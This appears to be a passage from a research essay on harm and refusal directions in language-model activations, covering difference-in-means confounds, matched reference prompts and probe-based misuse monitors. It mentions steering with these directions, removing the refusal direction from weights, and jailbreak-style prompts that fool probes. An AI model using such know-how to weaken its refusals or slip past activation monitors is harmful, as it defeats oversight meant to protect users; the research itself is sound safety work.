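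The interventions are better evidence that harmful requests and questions about the model are separate categories. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a combination of many learned features. Switching off the 250 features most associated with harmful requests cut refusals of those requests from 100 to 55 percent and left refusals of questions about the model at 100 percent. Switching off the features associated with questions about the model cut refusals of those questions to 35 percent, but refusals of harmful requests only to 95 percent.

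### The recomputation that would decide

No published study appears to have recomputed the geometry of one harm taxonomy with several safe sets, so the size of the anchor's effect in Shah and colleagues' study and in the Olmo study is unmeasured.

Measurements on other concepts show that it could be large. *The Pain Axis* (2026) compares a direction for pain with directions for fear and negative emotion under three constructions:

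| Construction | Pain–fear cosine | Pain–negative emotion cosine |
|---|---|---|
| The study's main recipe | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Common neutral baseline, with denoising | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Common baseline of pooled control texts | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The last two rows both use one baseline for every direction, so sharing a baseline isn't enough to produce high cosines. It matters where the baseline lies. (The denoising may account for part of the difference.)

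Gangloff's mathematical concepts allow a rough check of the cosine formula on real activations. Generic mathematics was 1.4 to 1.6 times as far from non-mathematical text as a typical concept was from generic mathematics. With these ratios as D/r, the formula predicts cosines of 0.66 to 0.72, and the measured averages were 0.68 to 0.84. With the single baseline, texts about a concept scored almost as high on unrelated concepts as on the broader concept they belonged to. Centring on the average of all the concepts reduced the unrelated scores to about zero, and the related scores stood out in all four models.

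The equivalent test for harm would keep the model, layer, token positions and harmful prompts fixed. A researcher would compute the category means once, subtract the average of each of several safe sets in turn, and report the cosines and the energy on the top component each time. The safe sets would be Alpaca, a second general instruction set, and lawful prompts on the same subjects as the harmful ones. Applying this test to Shah and colleagues' study would also require retraining the probes against each safe set, preferably with far more than 10 prompts per group.

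The next step is to subtract the grand mean and repeat the decomposition. The average cosine is then useless as evidence, because *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that K centred vectors of equal length have a mean cosine of −1/(K − 1) for any data. For Olmo's seven categories, that is −0.17. The useful evidence is how widely the cosines spread around that value and which pairs lie above it. Sampling noise also spreads energy over many directions, so the researcher should keep only the structure that recurs in separate halves of the prompts.

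It would also help to run a control that replaces the 55 harms with 55 harmless topics from another instruction set, such as Dolly, and keeps Alpaca as the reference. If one direction again held 95 percent of the energy, the original result would be little evidence about harm in particular. If the share were much lower for harmless topics, and stayed high for harms under every safe set, a peculiarity of Alpaca would be an unlikely explanation.

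Much of this would take little compute for Olmo. Maruyama and Pace have published their category averages and directions, so anyone can compute the distances and the centred cosines without running the model. Each additional safe set requires only one new average per checkpoint.

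## Topic, wording and refusal inside the harmful-harmless contrast

A harm direction can have the wrong content even when nobody compares it with another direction. AdvBench and Alpaca prompts differ in intent, topic, phrasing and whether the model refuses them, and the difference in means includes all four.

Suppose that each feature k of a prompt adds its own vector vₖ to the activation. If a share pₖ of the harmful prompts and a share qₖ of the safe prompts have the feature, then

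d = Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ) vₖ

A feature's weight in the harm direction d is how much more often it occurs with harmful prompts than with harmless ones, whether or not it has anything to do with harm. In an invented example, harmful intent occurs in all of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, crime vocabulary in 90 and 5 percent, and refusal in 98 and 1 percent. The weights are then 1, 0.85 and 0.97, so d is close to an unweighted sum of the three feature directions.

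### Harm and refusal in a two-by-two table

Refusal is especially hard to separate from harm because safety training teaches models to refuse harmful prompts. A prompt can be harmful or benign, and the model can refuse or answer it, which gives four groups. Let m be the mean activation for benign prompts that the model answers. Let H be the change from m when the prompt is harmful, R the change when the model refuses, and I the interaction, which is whatever harm and refusal together add beyond H + R.

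| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Benign prompt | m | m + R |
| Harmful prompt | m + H | m + H + R + I |

Subtracting one group's mean from another's gives:

| Subtraction | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmful refused − benign answered | H + R + I |
| Harmful answered − benign answered | H |
| Harmful refused − benign refused | H + I |
| Benign refused − benign answered | R |
| Harmful refused − harmful answered | R + I |

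The first row mixes all the effects together. The second row isolates the effect of harm among answered prompts, and the third does so among refused prompts. The last two rows do the same for refusal.

The standard recipe nearly matches the first row. If the model refuses a share p of the harmful set and a share q of the safe set, the difference in means is H + (p − q)R + pI. Chat models refuse nearly all of AdvBench and answer nearly all of Alpaca, so p is close to 1 and q is close to 0. The difference therefore includes both H and nearly all of R, which explains how Arditi and colleagues could call the result a refusal direction while Aziz and colleagues called theirs a harmfulness direction.

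The split into H, R and I also depends on using the benign answered group as the reference. One could instead average the harm effect over refused and answered prompts, which gives H + I/2, and average the refusal effect over harmful and benign prompts, which gives R + I/2. These add up to the same vector as the first row, with no interaction left over, but "the harm effect" now means an average over refused and answered prompts rather than the effect among answered prompts alone.

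A practical obstacle is that models often answer almost no harmful requests. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tried adding answered harmful requests to a training set of refused ones. In 14 of 15 models, refusals still made up at least 95 percent of the harmful examples, because the models answered almost none of the requests in the source datasets.

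The prompts in the rarer groups are also unusual. A model doesn't refuse at random, so the harmful prompts it answers may be milder or more obscure than those it refuses, and the benign prompts it refuses may sound more alarming than those it answers. The subtraction "benign refused − benign answered" therefore contains R plus whatever features of the refused prompts provoked the refusal.

### Directions from benign refusals

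*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports directions built from these four groups in Gemma 2 9B. The main direction compared 11,872 harmful prompts that the model refused with 8,048 benign prompts that it answered. The researchers then drew 32 prompts from each group 100 times and recomputed the direction. The recomputed directions had a mean cosine of 0.96 with the original, and none fell below 0.90. Directions that compared refused benign prompts with answered benign prompts had a mean cosine of about 0.10 with the original (standard deviation 0.07).

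Sampling noise explains little of the gap between the harmful-refusal and benign-refusal directions, which have a cosine of 0.10. When the researchers estimated each direction on separate halves of the data, the two estimates had a cosine of 0.92 for harmful refusals and 0.77 for benign refusals. The usual correction for noise, dividing 0.10 by √(0.92 × 0.77), raises it only to 0.12. The common reference probably didn't cause the gap either, since it tends to make directions look more alike.

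In the notation above, 0.10 is the cosine between H + R + I and R. If the interaction I were zero and H were perpendicular to R, the harm effect H would be about ten times as long as the refusal effect R. That would be surprising for activations read just before the model's reply.

There could also be a large interaction, which we can test with the same data. Without an interaction, "harmful refused − harmful answered" and "benign refused − benign answered" would both equal R, so their cosine would be close to 1. The measured cosine was 0.28, and noise alone would have lowered it only to about 0.8. So either the model represents refusals of harmful and benign prompts differently, or the prompts in the groups differ so much that the subtractions don't isolate refusal. We can't distinguish these two explanations using the group means.

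A check on another dataset at least partly supports the second explanation. XSTest contains safe prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The researchers built a benign-refusal direction from 23 XSTest prompts that the model had wrongly refused and 32 benign prompts that it had answered. Its cosine similarity was 0.15 with the benign-refusal directions from the large dataset and 0.53 with the harmful-refusal directions. Refusals provoked by alarming words looked more like refusals of harmful requests than like other benign refusals. With 23 refused prompts, this result is only suggestive, but it indicates that "benign refusal" covers several things.

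The figure of 0.10 is therefore good evidence that the main direction isn't a pure refusal direction. It is weaker evidence that the direction represents harm, because a direction that tracked crime vocabulary or topic would also separate harmful refusals from most benign ones.

Cosines near the end of the template also need to be compared with a higher chance level. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that activations effectively use only about 9 to 15 dimensions at the token where the four models studied commit to a reply. Directions in such a small space are often similar by chance. In an OLMo model, the 95th percentile for chance cosines was 0.41, whereas a typical chance cosine would be about 0.01 if activations varied equally in all dimensions. If Gemma is similar, a cosine of 0.4 at this token would be weak evidence of a relationship.

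Models also decline questions for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) computed directions by contrasting unanswerable questions, such as those with false premises, with answerable ones. The component these directions share aligns only partly with a safety-refusal direction. But the safety-refusal direction is AdvBench minus Alpaca, so it contains harmful content (H) as well as refusal (R). The partial alignment could mean that the two kinds of declining differ, or only that the safety-refusal direction includes harmful content and the shared component doesn't.

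### Separating harmfulness from refusal by token position

Researchers can also read the activations at a different token instead of changing which groups they subtract. Zhao and colleagues located two clusters, harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it accepted. They then checked which cluster was closer to the exceptions, which were harmful prompts that the model accepted and harmless prompts that it refused. At the last token of the instruction, the exceptions lay closer to the cluster that matched their harmfulness. At the last token of the template, they lay closer to the cluster that matched whether the model had refused them.

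They therefore took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. The cosine between the two was around 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction to the model's activations on a harmless request makes it refuse, so ordinary steering can't show that the two represent different things.

The reply-inversion test separates the effect of judging a request harmful from the effect of tending to refuse it. The researchers followed each request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that judges the request harmful should therefore give the agreeable answer, "Certainly", while a tendency to refuse would push it towards "No".

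| Request | Without steering | With harmfulness direction | With refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The bomb example tests the refusal direction better than the cake example, where "No" is already the right answer and an ineffective vector would give the same result. In the bomb example, adding the refusal direction changes a correct "Certainly" to a wrong "No", which suggests that the direction promotes negative replies whether or not they are true.

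The test shows that the two vectors have different effects, but not that the harmfulness direction contains only harm. Adding the average topic of AdvBench to a request for a cake might also make a model say the request could cause harm. Both directions come from harmful and harmless sets that differ in topic and phrasing, and changing the token doesn't remove those differences.

The separation also depends on the layer. Chua and colleagues computed both directions from the same 600 prompts in Llama 3.1 8B. The cosine similarity between the two peaked around layer 12 and then fell, and at layer 27 they were nearly perpendicular. A researcher who reads activations from a middle layer could therefore get a vector that mostly coincides with the refusal direction, even at the recommended token.

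### Checking the separation across fifteen models

Mishra and colleagues tested the claim about token position on prompts that one model refused and another answered. A harm score that reflects only the prompt can't match both models' decisions. Their statistic is zero for any score that the two models share and positive when each model's score tracks its own behaviour. For Latent Guard, the detector that Zhao and colleagues built from these activations, the statistic was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the end of the template. It reached 0.45 when the score was the model's own probability of starting its reply with a refusal phrase.

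This supports the finding that refusal is strong at the later token and weak at the earlier one. But Mishra and colleagues also question the original evidence. Zhao and colleagues had found accepted harmful prompts by removing the closing template tokens, which reduces refusals. When Mishra and colleagues repeated this on 18 models, the drop in refusals came mostly from incoherent replies. In Llama 3 8B, the number of "accepted" harmful prompts rose from 39 to 226, mostly without real compliance.

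Even with the template in place, the labels can be wrong. A common shortcut is to count a reply as an answer if it contains no standard refusal phrase. An audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that passed this test found that only 13 gave harmful help. Many of the others were partial or sanitized answers, or refusals in different words. A group of answered harmful prompts with this many labeling errors can't cleanly isolate H.

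If refusal mostly doesn't influence the earlier token, wording becomes the main concern. Mishra and colleagues compared Latent Guard with a classifier that sees only which words and word pairs a prompt contains. They trained both on 2,000 examples per class and tested them on 2,248 prompts that had been reworded to make harmful requests look less harmful and harmless ones look more harmful. The word-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.75, and Latent Guard had 0.65. A linear probe on the activations reached 0.81, slightly above the 0.79 of a similar classifier that used a separate text-embedding model. Most of what these methods read from the activations was therefore available from the text without the chat model, which fits the high scores of even an untrained Olmo network.

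Both problems appear with one harmless prompt, which asks for four synonyms for "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. Llama 3 8B answered it, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the end of the instruction, a false alarm caused by the word "murder". Gemma 3 12B refused it, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the end of the template, where the activations reflect the refusal.

### Harmful wording without harmful content

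The same two-by-two layout applies to content and format. Training a classifier on AdvBench and Alpaca covers only two of the four combinations: harmful content in AdvBench's format and benign content in Alpaca's.

The rewritten prompts in Wang and colleagues' study supply one missing combination, benign content in the harmful format. With Alpaca as the safe set and AdvBench as the harmful set, their classifiers had the following accuracy:

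| Model | Original test prompts | Harmful content replaced | Replaced, then paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The correct label in the last two columns is "benign", so 24.4 percent accuracy means the classifier flagged about three quarters of the harmless prompts. Two other types of classifier did about as badly.

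Wang and colleagues also tested harmful content in an unfamiliar format. They trained classifiers on Alpaca and one of two collections of harmful questions, then tested them on AdvBench and HarmBench. Across seven models, the classifiers recognized between 0 and 43 percent of the harmful prompts, although their accuracy was almost 99 percent or higher on data like their training set. In both combinations missing from the training data, the classifiers' predictions mostly depended on format.

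The recovery after paraphrasing suggests that instruction format matters a great deal. But Wang and colleagues paraphrased only the harmless rewrites, not the harmful originals, so the results don't show whether the classifiers would still flag a paraphrased request for a bomb. If they would, content matters too, and otherwise format accounts for nearly all of their behavior. The paraphrases may also have moved closer to the safe set in style, because GPT-4o wrote them and an earlier OpenAI model wrote Alpaca.

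Individual words also influence the classifiers, which flagged 40 to 80 percent of XSTest's safe prompts. These prompts share trigger words with harmful requests but not their format. The rewritten prompts may have kept some of these cues, because GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacement words with a similar sound or form, such as "book" for "bomb".

Wang and colleagues argue that the models themselves understand harm, because the models classified at least 96 percent of prompts correctly when asked directly. This check used the original datasets, where a model judging by format could also have done well. Asking the models about the rewritten prompts would be a stronger test.

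### How far a single word moves the activations

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured the effect of vocabulary while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. They took 96 prompts and appended one word to each, either a harm word or a neutral word of the same length, such as "bomb" or "garden". They repeated this for 24 pairs of words and subtracted the two activations at the end of the template in Qwen 3.5 4B. For prompt p and word pair w, the difference splits into

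D(p, w) = average shift + prompt effect + word effect + interaction

The average shift across all prompts and words accounted for 30 percent of the total squared length, prompt effects for 32 percent, word effects for 15 percent, and the interaction between prompt and word for the remaining 23 percent. For 21 of the 24 harm words, the word's mean direction had a cosine of 0.82 to 0.96 with the average shift, so most harm words move the activation in similar directions.

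AdvBench contains far more of these words than Alpaca, so a difference in means taken at this token probably includes the same shift. This component could look like a general representation of harm because it appears for weapons, crime and abuse alike. Appending an unrelated harm word to prompts that all eight tested models had answered raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 percentage points, and adding the shift directly to the activations also raised them. A steering experiment can therefore succeed even if the vector mostly reflects vocabulary.

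Wording and content can't always be separated, though. In a follow-up, Zhang and colleagues appended the ten words with the strongest effect to harmless prompts. In 98.6 percent of refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so the word may have changed how the model interpreted what the user wanted.

### Why centring may leave a confound in place

A shared component and a confound are different problems. A shared component is a term that several vectors all contain. It makes them look alike, and it matters only when someone compares them. A confound is a feature, such as crime vocabulary or refusal, that accompanies harm in the data without being part of it. It can distort a single vector, and it can make two vectors look either more or less similar than the harms they represent.

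Centring removes a confound only if it is equally common in every category, as when every harmful prompt is a blunt command.

Centring the category vectors, by subtracting their mean from each, does not fully remove refusal, because models refuse some kinds of harm more often than others. Suppose a refusal adds the same vector R in every category, and the model refuses 90 percent of fraud prompts, 90 percent of violence prompts and 30 percent of prompts asking for risky financial advice. The average is 70 percent, so after centring, the fraud and violence vectors each contain 0.2R and the financial advice vector contains −0.4R.

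Now let the three categories' own components be perpendicular and equally long, and let R be perpendicular to them and five times as long. The centred cosines are:

| Pair | Equal refusal rates | Refusal rates of 90, 90 and 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and violence | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| Fraud and financial advice | −0.50 | −0.84 |
| Violence and financial advice | −0.50 | −0.84 |

A researcher could conclude that the model groups fraud with violence and treats financial advice as their opposite, when the pattern comes entirely from refusal rates. Changing the safe set wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the safe mean has already cancelled out.

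Computing each category's mean from refused prompts alone would equalize the refusal rates, and centring would then remove R. This works only if refusal has the same effect in every category, and it keeps just 30 percent of the financial advice prompts, probably the most alarming ones. Wording is harder to equalize by selecting prompts, because few existing datasets contain harmful and harmless requests in the same words. Researchers usually have to write matched prompts instead.

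## The case for an ordinary harmless set

Most studies of harm directions subtract the average activation on general instructions, such as Alpaca's. A good argument for this choice is that a deployed monitor has to pick harmful requests out of everything else people type, most of which is ordinary. If the right baseline depends on the question being asked, ordinary requests are the right baseline for monitoring. Supporters can add that the direction hardly changes when researchers draw new prompts, and that it keeps working in other models and languages. A direction that only reflected quirks of one dataset would presumably not be this stable or general.

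### Traffic as the comparison

Alpaca doesn't have to include every kind of harmless request for this argument to work. Suppose that a share p of harmless traffic concerns sensitive subjects, such as locks or drug doses, and that the rest is everyday requests. The direction computed against real traffic is then

d = mean(harmful) − mean(everyday) − p × (mean(sensitive) − mean(everyday))

If p is 1 percent, the last term hardly matters. A safe set with no sensitive requests would give almost the same direction, as long as its average is close to that of everyday traffic.

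By the same reasoning, sampling real traffic would do little to prevent false alarms on sensitive subjects. In the earlier toy example, the activations were (1, 1) for burglary, (0, 0) for bread and (0, 1) for the locksmith. If 99 percent of harmless traffic is about bread and 1 percent is the locksmith's question, the direction is (1, 0.99), and the locksmith's question scores 0.99. A threshold halfway between the harmful and harmless averages would be about 1.00, barely above that score. A threshold of 1.5 would classify all three correctly, because burglary scores 1.99. The choice of threshold can therefore matter as much as the direction.

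It is less clear whether Alpaca's average is close to that of everyday traffic, because Alpaca's machine-written instructions are single requests, while real users also paste in code and hold long conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* measured false alarms from its cyberattack detectors on user traffic with personal information removed, rather than relying on a general instruction set. It tested them separately on harmless security questions that superficially resemble attacks.

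### Five prompt sets with a cosine of 0.939

In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced a score for how far fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals. The score uses a direction computed as the difference in means between only 11 harmful and 11 safe prompts. To check whether the choice of prompts mattered, they built four more sets of the same size and recomputed the direction in Llama 3.1 8B. The cosine similarity between directions averaged 0.939 over the ten pairs of sets and ranged from 0.888 to 0.974. Each direction also scored the harmful prompts from other sets almost as high as those from its own.

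This is good evidence of stability, but not under a change of reference class. Huang and colleagues replaced the harmful and safe prompts together, and they don't describe any new set as using a different kind of safe prompt. The original safe prompts were similar in structure to the harmful ones, so they weren't a general instruction set like Alpaca.

A rough calculation suggests that the five sets behave like five samples of the same kind of text. If two directions come from independent samples with n prompts on each side, their expected cosine is about

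1 / (1 + k/n)

where k is the variance of the activations within the two classes, added together and divided by the squared length of the true difference. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports a mean cosine of 0.983 for repeated draws of 32 refused and 32 benign prompts from one dataset in Gemma 2 9B. That gives k ≈ 0.54, and with 11 prompts per side the formula predicts a cosine of 0.95. The models and prompts differ, so the comparison is loose, but sampling noise alone could explain most of the gap between 0.939 and 1.

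The Gemma results also show how much a change of class can alter the direction. Within each group of refused prompts, such as hate speech or requests with missing information, directions computed from fresh samples had mean cosines of 0.96 to 0.99. Directions from different groups typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. Ten of the 11 groups shared a pool of benign prompts, so the differences among those ten came from the refused prompts.

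The opposite experiment would keep the harmful prompts and change the kind of safe prompt. Because the direction is the difference between the two averages, moving the safe average by a given vector changes the direction just as much as moving the harmful average by that vector. A cosine of 0.98 between directions computed from fresh samples does not rule out a cosine of 0.5 between directions computed with different reference classes.

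### Harmful intent in 12 models

Llorente-Saguer provides the broadest evidence that the standard contrast works for detection. The study covered four families of small models, each in three versions: base, chat, and chat with the refusal direction removed from the weights. It fitted each direction on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, then tested it on two other sources of harmful prompts and on XSTest, the set of safe prompts with alarming vocabulary.

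| Harmful source | AUROC against Alpaca | AUROC against XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

These averages are for a direction trained to maximize a smooth version of AUROC. The plain difference in means did almost as well, with an overall AUROC of 0.975 compared with 0.982. But two directions with similar AUROCs can differ more at the low false-alarm rates that a monitor needs. With a threshold that flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts, the trained direction caught 80 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 71 percent for the difference in means.

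The trained direction lay 9° on average from the difference in means, and never more than 25°. Training started at the difference in means, which explains some of this agreement. Another method scores a prompt by the angle between its activation and a learned vector. It had an AUROC of 0.962 even though its vector lay 73° from the difference in means.

This large angle is weak evidence that the methods detect different things. The learned vector lay 21° on average, and at most 42°, from the mean Alpaca activation, where its training started. Angles measured from the Alpaca mean detected harm poorly, with an average AUROC below 0.78, so the learned vector's ability to detect harm probably depends mostly on its tilt away from that mean. If the tilt runs along the difference in means, the two methods use much the same information.

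The two directions from different token readings, also about 73° apart, each had an AUROC above 0.90 on the other's activations. Many vectors can detect harmful prompts, so a high AUROC doesn't show that a particular one is the model's representation of harm. Every method used the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, so none of the angles show how a different safe set would have changed the directions.

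### Transfer to other models

The activation coordinates of unrelated models have no common meaning, so researchers can't take a direction from Llama and apply it to Gemma. A method succeeds across model families if it works when repeated in each one. A direction can transfer only between related models, such as a chat model and its fine-tuned versions.

Probes and harm directions often transfer very well between related models. Cao and colleagues trained probes on eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests in every version, including those that now complied with most harmful requests. The result was the same for requests from other sources and for pairs matched for length. Llorente-Saguer found that directions from base models lost at most 0.010 AUROC when applied to other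 versions in three model families.

Gemma 3 was the exception. Its base and chat directions were 73° apart. At a 1 percent false alarm rate, the base direction caught 17.5 percent of harmful prompts in the chat model, while the chat model's own direction caught 75 percent. Using the base direction lowered the AUROC only from 0.979 to 0.922.

If a harm direction still works after the model is fine-tuned, a monitor built on it may keep working after an update, which is useful in practice. But this is little evidence that the reference class was a good choice, because the fine-tuned model probably still distinguishes crime from homework exercises, whether or not the researcher meant that distinction by harm.

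### Transfer to 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues computed a direction from ten languages that are common on the web and tested it in 23 languages, using three chat models. It separated harmful from harmless prompts well above chance in every language, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most cases. But the models' refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 88 percent in the common languages to 44 percent in the six rarest.

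The prompts extend a collection from *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), which used Google Translate to translate English prompts into 13 other languages. All the harmless prompts come from Alpaca. Translation removes some cues, since an English phrase or spelling can't explain success in Burmese or Amharic. But it preserves the subject matter and type of task, so a model that distinguishes planning a crime from editing a sentence could succeed in all 23 languages.

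Two more tests used harmful prompts from other collections, including Indonesian ones that native speakers wrote or edited. The best classifiers reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts) of 0.89 for Qwen, 0.90 for Gemma and 0.71 for Llama on the Indonesian prompts. These results make it less likely that the direction depends specifically on AdvBench. They don't test whether it depends on Alpaca, because Aziz and colleagues kept the same harmless prompts, translated where necessary.

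The threshold transferred less well than the direction. Harmful prompts in rare languages had lower scores, so a threshold from the common languages could miss them. One or two labelled examples per class often improved the classification. Aziz and colleagues also used a classifier to decide when to add or remove the harm direction, and measured the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones. In Llama's rare languages, this difference fell from 27 to 19 percentage points when they calibrated only on common languages, but rose to 42 with 32 examples per class from the target language. A monitor's performance in one language therefore doesn't reliably predict its performance in another, even if the direction still ranks prompts well.

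### False alarms on sensitive subjects

A low overall false-alarm rate can coexist with a very high rate for people who ask about sensitive subjects. Suppose a monitor sees a million requests, with these invented numbers:

| Kind of request | Requests | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 80% | 800 |
| Harmless, everyday | 989,000 | 0.1% | 989 |
| Harmless, sensitive | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 |

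The monitor flags only 0.5 percent of harmless requests, but 69 percent of its alarms are harmless requests about sensitive subjects, and only 14 percent are harmful requests. A test on Alpaca alone would have measured the 0.1 percent false alarm rate on ordinary requests and missed the 40 percent rate on harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

A rate of 40 percent is plausible, because Wang and colleagues' classifiers flagged 40 to 80 percent of XSTest's safe prompts. *SafeSwitch* (2025) gives examples of harmless questions that its activation probes flagged, including one about killing a mosquito and one about discrimination under Jim Crow, but these examples don't show how common such errors are.

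Llorente-Saguer's high AUROC on XSTest may be compatible with Wang and colleagues' result, because AUROC measures only ranking. XSTest prompts could score below nearly all harmful prompts and still lie above a threshold set using Alpaca. The two studies also used different models and token positions, so the threshold may not fully explain their different results.

The choice of harmless test prompts can also affect other safety classifiers. Llorente-Saguer tested ShieldGemma, a separate model with 9 billion parameters, at thresholds that flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts. ShieldGemma caught 80 to 95 percent of harmful prompts when the harmless ones came from Alpaca, but only 15 to 31 percent when they came from XSTest. WildGuard, another classifier, caught at least 97 percent in both cases, so sensitive but harmless prompts can be separated from harmful ones.

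Adding alarming but harmless prompts to the safe set helps, though perhaps only with that type of prompt. Mishra and colleagues changed one or two words in 236 Alpaca instructions to make them sound violent or criminal. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged as many of these instructions as the model refused. Probes trained with many alarming but harmless examples caught 47 to 57 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the model refused. But at the same threshold, a linear probe at the request's last token flagged 59 percent of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, an attempt to trick the model into complying.

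### Detection in a stated setting

An ordinary harmless set is a reasonable default for a monitor meant to separate harmful requests from everyday ones. The monitor's developers should state which model, languages and kinds of traffic they tested, and report false alarms separately for everyday and sensitive requests. Llorente-Saguer similarly recommends describing the harmless test prompts and reporting results at a low false-alarm rate. Claims about the monitor's performance shouldn't extend far beyond the tested setting. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that covering biological weapons would require separate training data and evaluations, and leaves open whether its probes transfer to other deployed systems.

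The case for an ordinary set doesn't extend to claims about how categories of harm relate. In the earlier notation, each category's vector is (g − q) + cᵢ, where g is what the harms share, q is what is peculiar to the safe set, and cᵢ is particular to the category. If everyday traffic has the same peculiarity, q can help a monitor separate harmful requests from that traffic. But in a comparison of fraud with violence, q is the same unwanted term in both vectors and can inflate their cosine. A larger Alpaca sample doesn't remove q, so an inflated cosine would be just as high in another sample, and perhaps in another language.

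## Matched harmless prompts as the reference

Comparing fraud with violence requires a reference that doesn't add the same irrelevant term to both vectors. Researchers often propose matched harmless prompts, because if the harmful and harmless sets have the same topic and wording, their averages should differ mainly in intent.

### Equal topic and wording

Matching equalizes how often a feature occurs in the two sets, so whatever the two prompts in a pair share cancels out of the difference in means. One of Park and colleagues' harmful prompts asks for a plan to grow illegal cannabis at scale in a hidden indoor operation, and its harmless counterpart asks for the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. Gardening, secrecy and the request for a plan all cancel. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal as two sets that differ only in the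 target concept.

A feature that is unbalanced between the harmful and harmless prompts can badly distort the harm direction. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a training set where 95 percent of the harmful prompts but only 5 percent of the harmless ones had an adversarial style, such as role-play. Style therefore had a weight of 0.90 in the difference in means. In a small Gemma model, the resulting direction classified 94.7 percent of prompts correctly when the test set had the same mix of styles as the training set, 69.3 percent when the styles were balanced, and 44.0 percent when the link between style and harm was reversed.

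Balancing the styles in the training set would have removed this term without pairing. Karlekar and colleagues kept the imbalance and learned one direction shared by both styles, plus a perpendicular correction for each style. When the link between style and harm was reversed, the shared direction alone was 81.5 percent accurate in Gemma. In one layer of a Qwen model, it was only 44.5 percent accurate, compared with 24.0 percent for the difference in means, so a better method of fitting the direction doesn't always make up for unbalanced data.

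Researchers can also match the model's reply. In the jailbreak data of *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), each harmful request and its harmless counterpart use the same jailbreak prompt, and both examples end with the same refusal. A probe therefore can't use the wrapper or the reply to separate them, which removes one way of confusing harm with refusal.

### Paired differences and the difference in means

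Let xᵢ be a harmful prompt and yᵢ its harmless twin, for n pairs. Averaging the paired differences gives

(1/n) Σᵢ (h(xᵢ) − h(yᵢ)) = (1/n) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) − (1/n) Σᵢ h(yᵢ)

The right-hand side is the ordinary difference in means, so shuffling the twins to pair the cannabis prompt with a question about tax refunds would not change the vector. Pairing affects the vector only by determining which harmless prompts go into the safe set.

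Other statistics, such as the odds ratio, can change depending on whether one compares within pairs or ignores the matching. *Analysis of matched case-control studies* (Pearce, 2016) gives an invented example with 390 people who have a disease, each paired with a healthy control of similar age. Of these, 180 cases and 132 controls had some exposure, a difference of 48 people, or 12.3 percentage points. Counting by pairs gives the same difference, because only the case was exposed in 96 pairs and only the control in 48. But the odds ratio is 1.68 if one ignores the matching and 2.00 if one compares within pairs.

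The identity also fails if a researcher scales each paired difference to the same length before averaging, because the pairing then affects the resulting harm direction. It can fail, too, when some prompts have more alternatives than others. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) averages within each question first, so every question counts equally. Pooling all the answers would give more weight to questions with more answers.

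Discarding individual prompts can undo the matching. Li and colleagues built pairs of safe and unsafe requests to a music assistant, then dropped every prompt where the model's decision to refuse or answer disagreed with the label. This left 256 unsafe and 462 safe prompts in their hate dataset. A filter like this could make the topics unequal again if it were applied to the prompts used to compute a harm direction. Dropping both members of a pair when either fails the filter avoids this.

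### A separate anchor for each category

When each category has its own matched prompts, it also has its own anchor sᵢ, and its vector is

dᵢ = hᵢ − sᵢ

The fraud and violence vectors no longer share a subtracted point. If all the category means and anchors were independent random points, the cosine between two category vectors would be about 0, compared with 0.5 if both used the same random anchor. The sampling errors are also independent if no prompt appears in two reference sets.

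The cost is that the distances between category vectors now depend on the anchors:

dᵢ − dⱼ = (hᵢ − hⱼ) − (sᵢ − sⱼ)

The last term is zero with a single anchor, but with separate anchors two harms can look different because one has better-matched prompts than the other.

Suppose the first coordinate represents harmful intent, the second the topic of money and the third the topic of fighting. The mean for fraud is (1, 3, 0) and the mean for violence is (1, 0, 3), again with invented numbers.

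| Reference | Fraud vector | Violence vector | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) for both | (1, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 3) | 0.10 | 4.24 |
| Fully matched: (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Violence partly matched: (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 2) | 0.45 | 2.00 |

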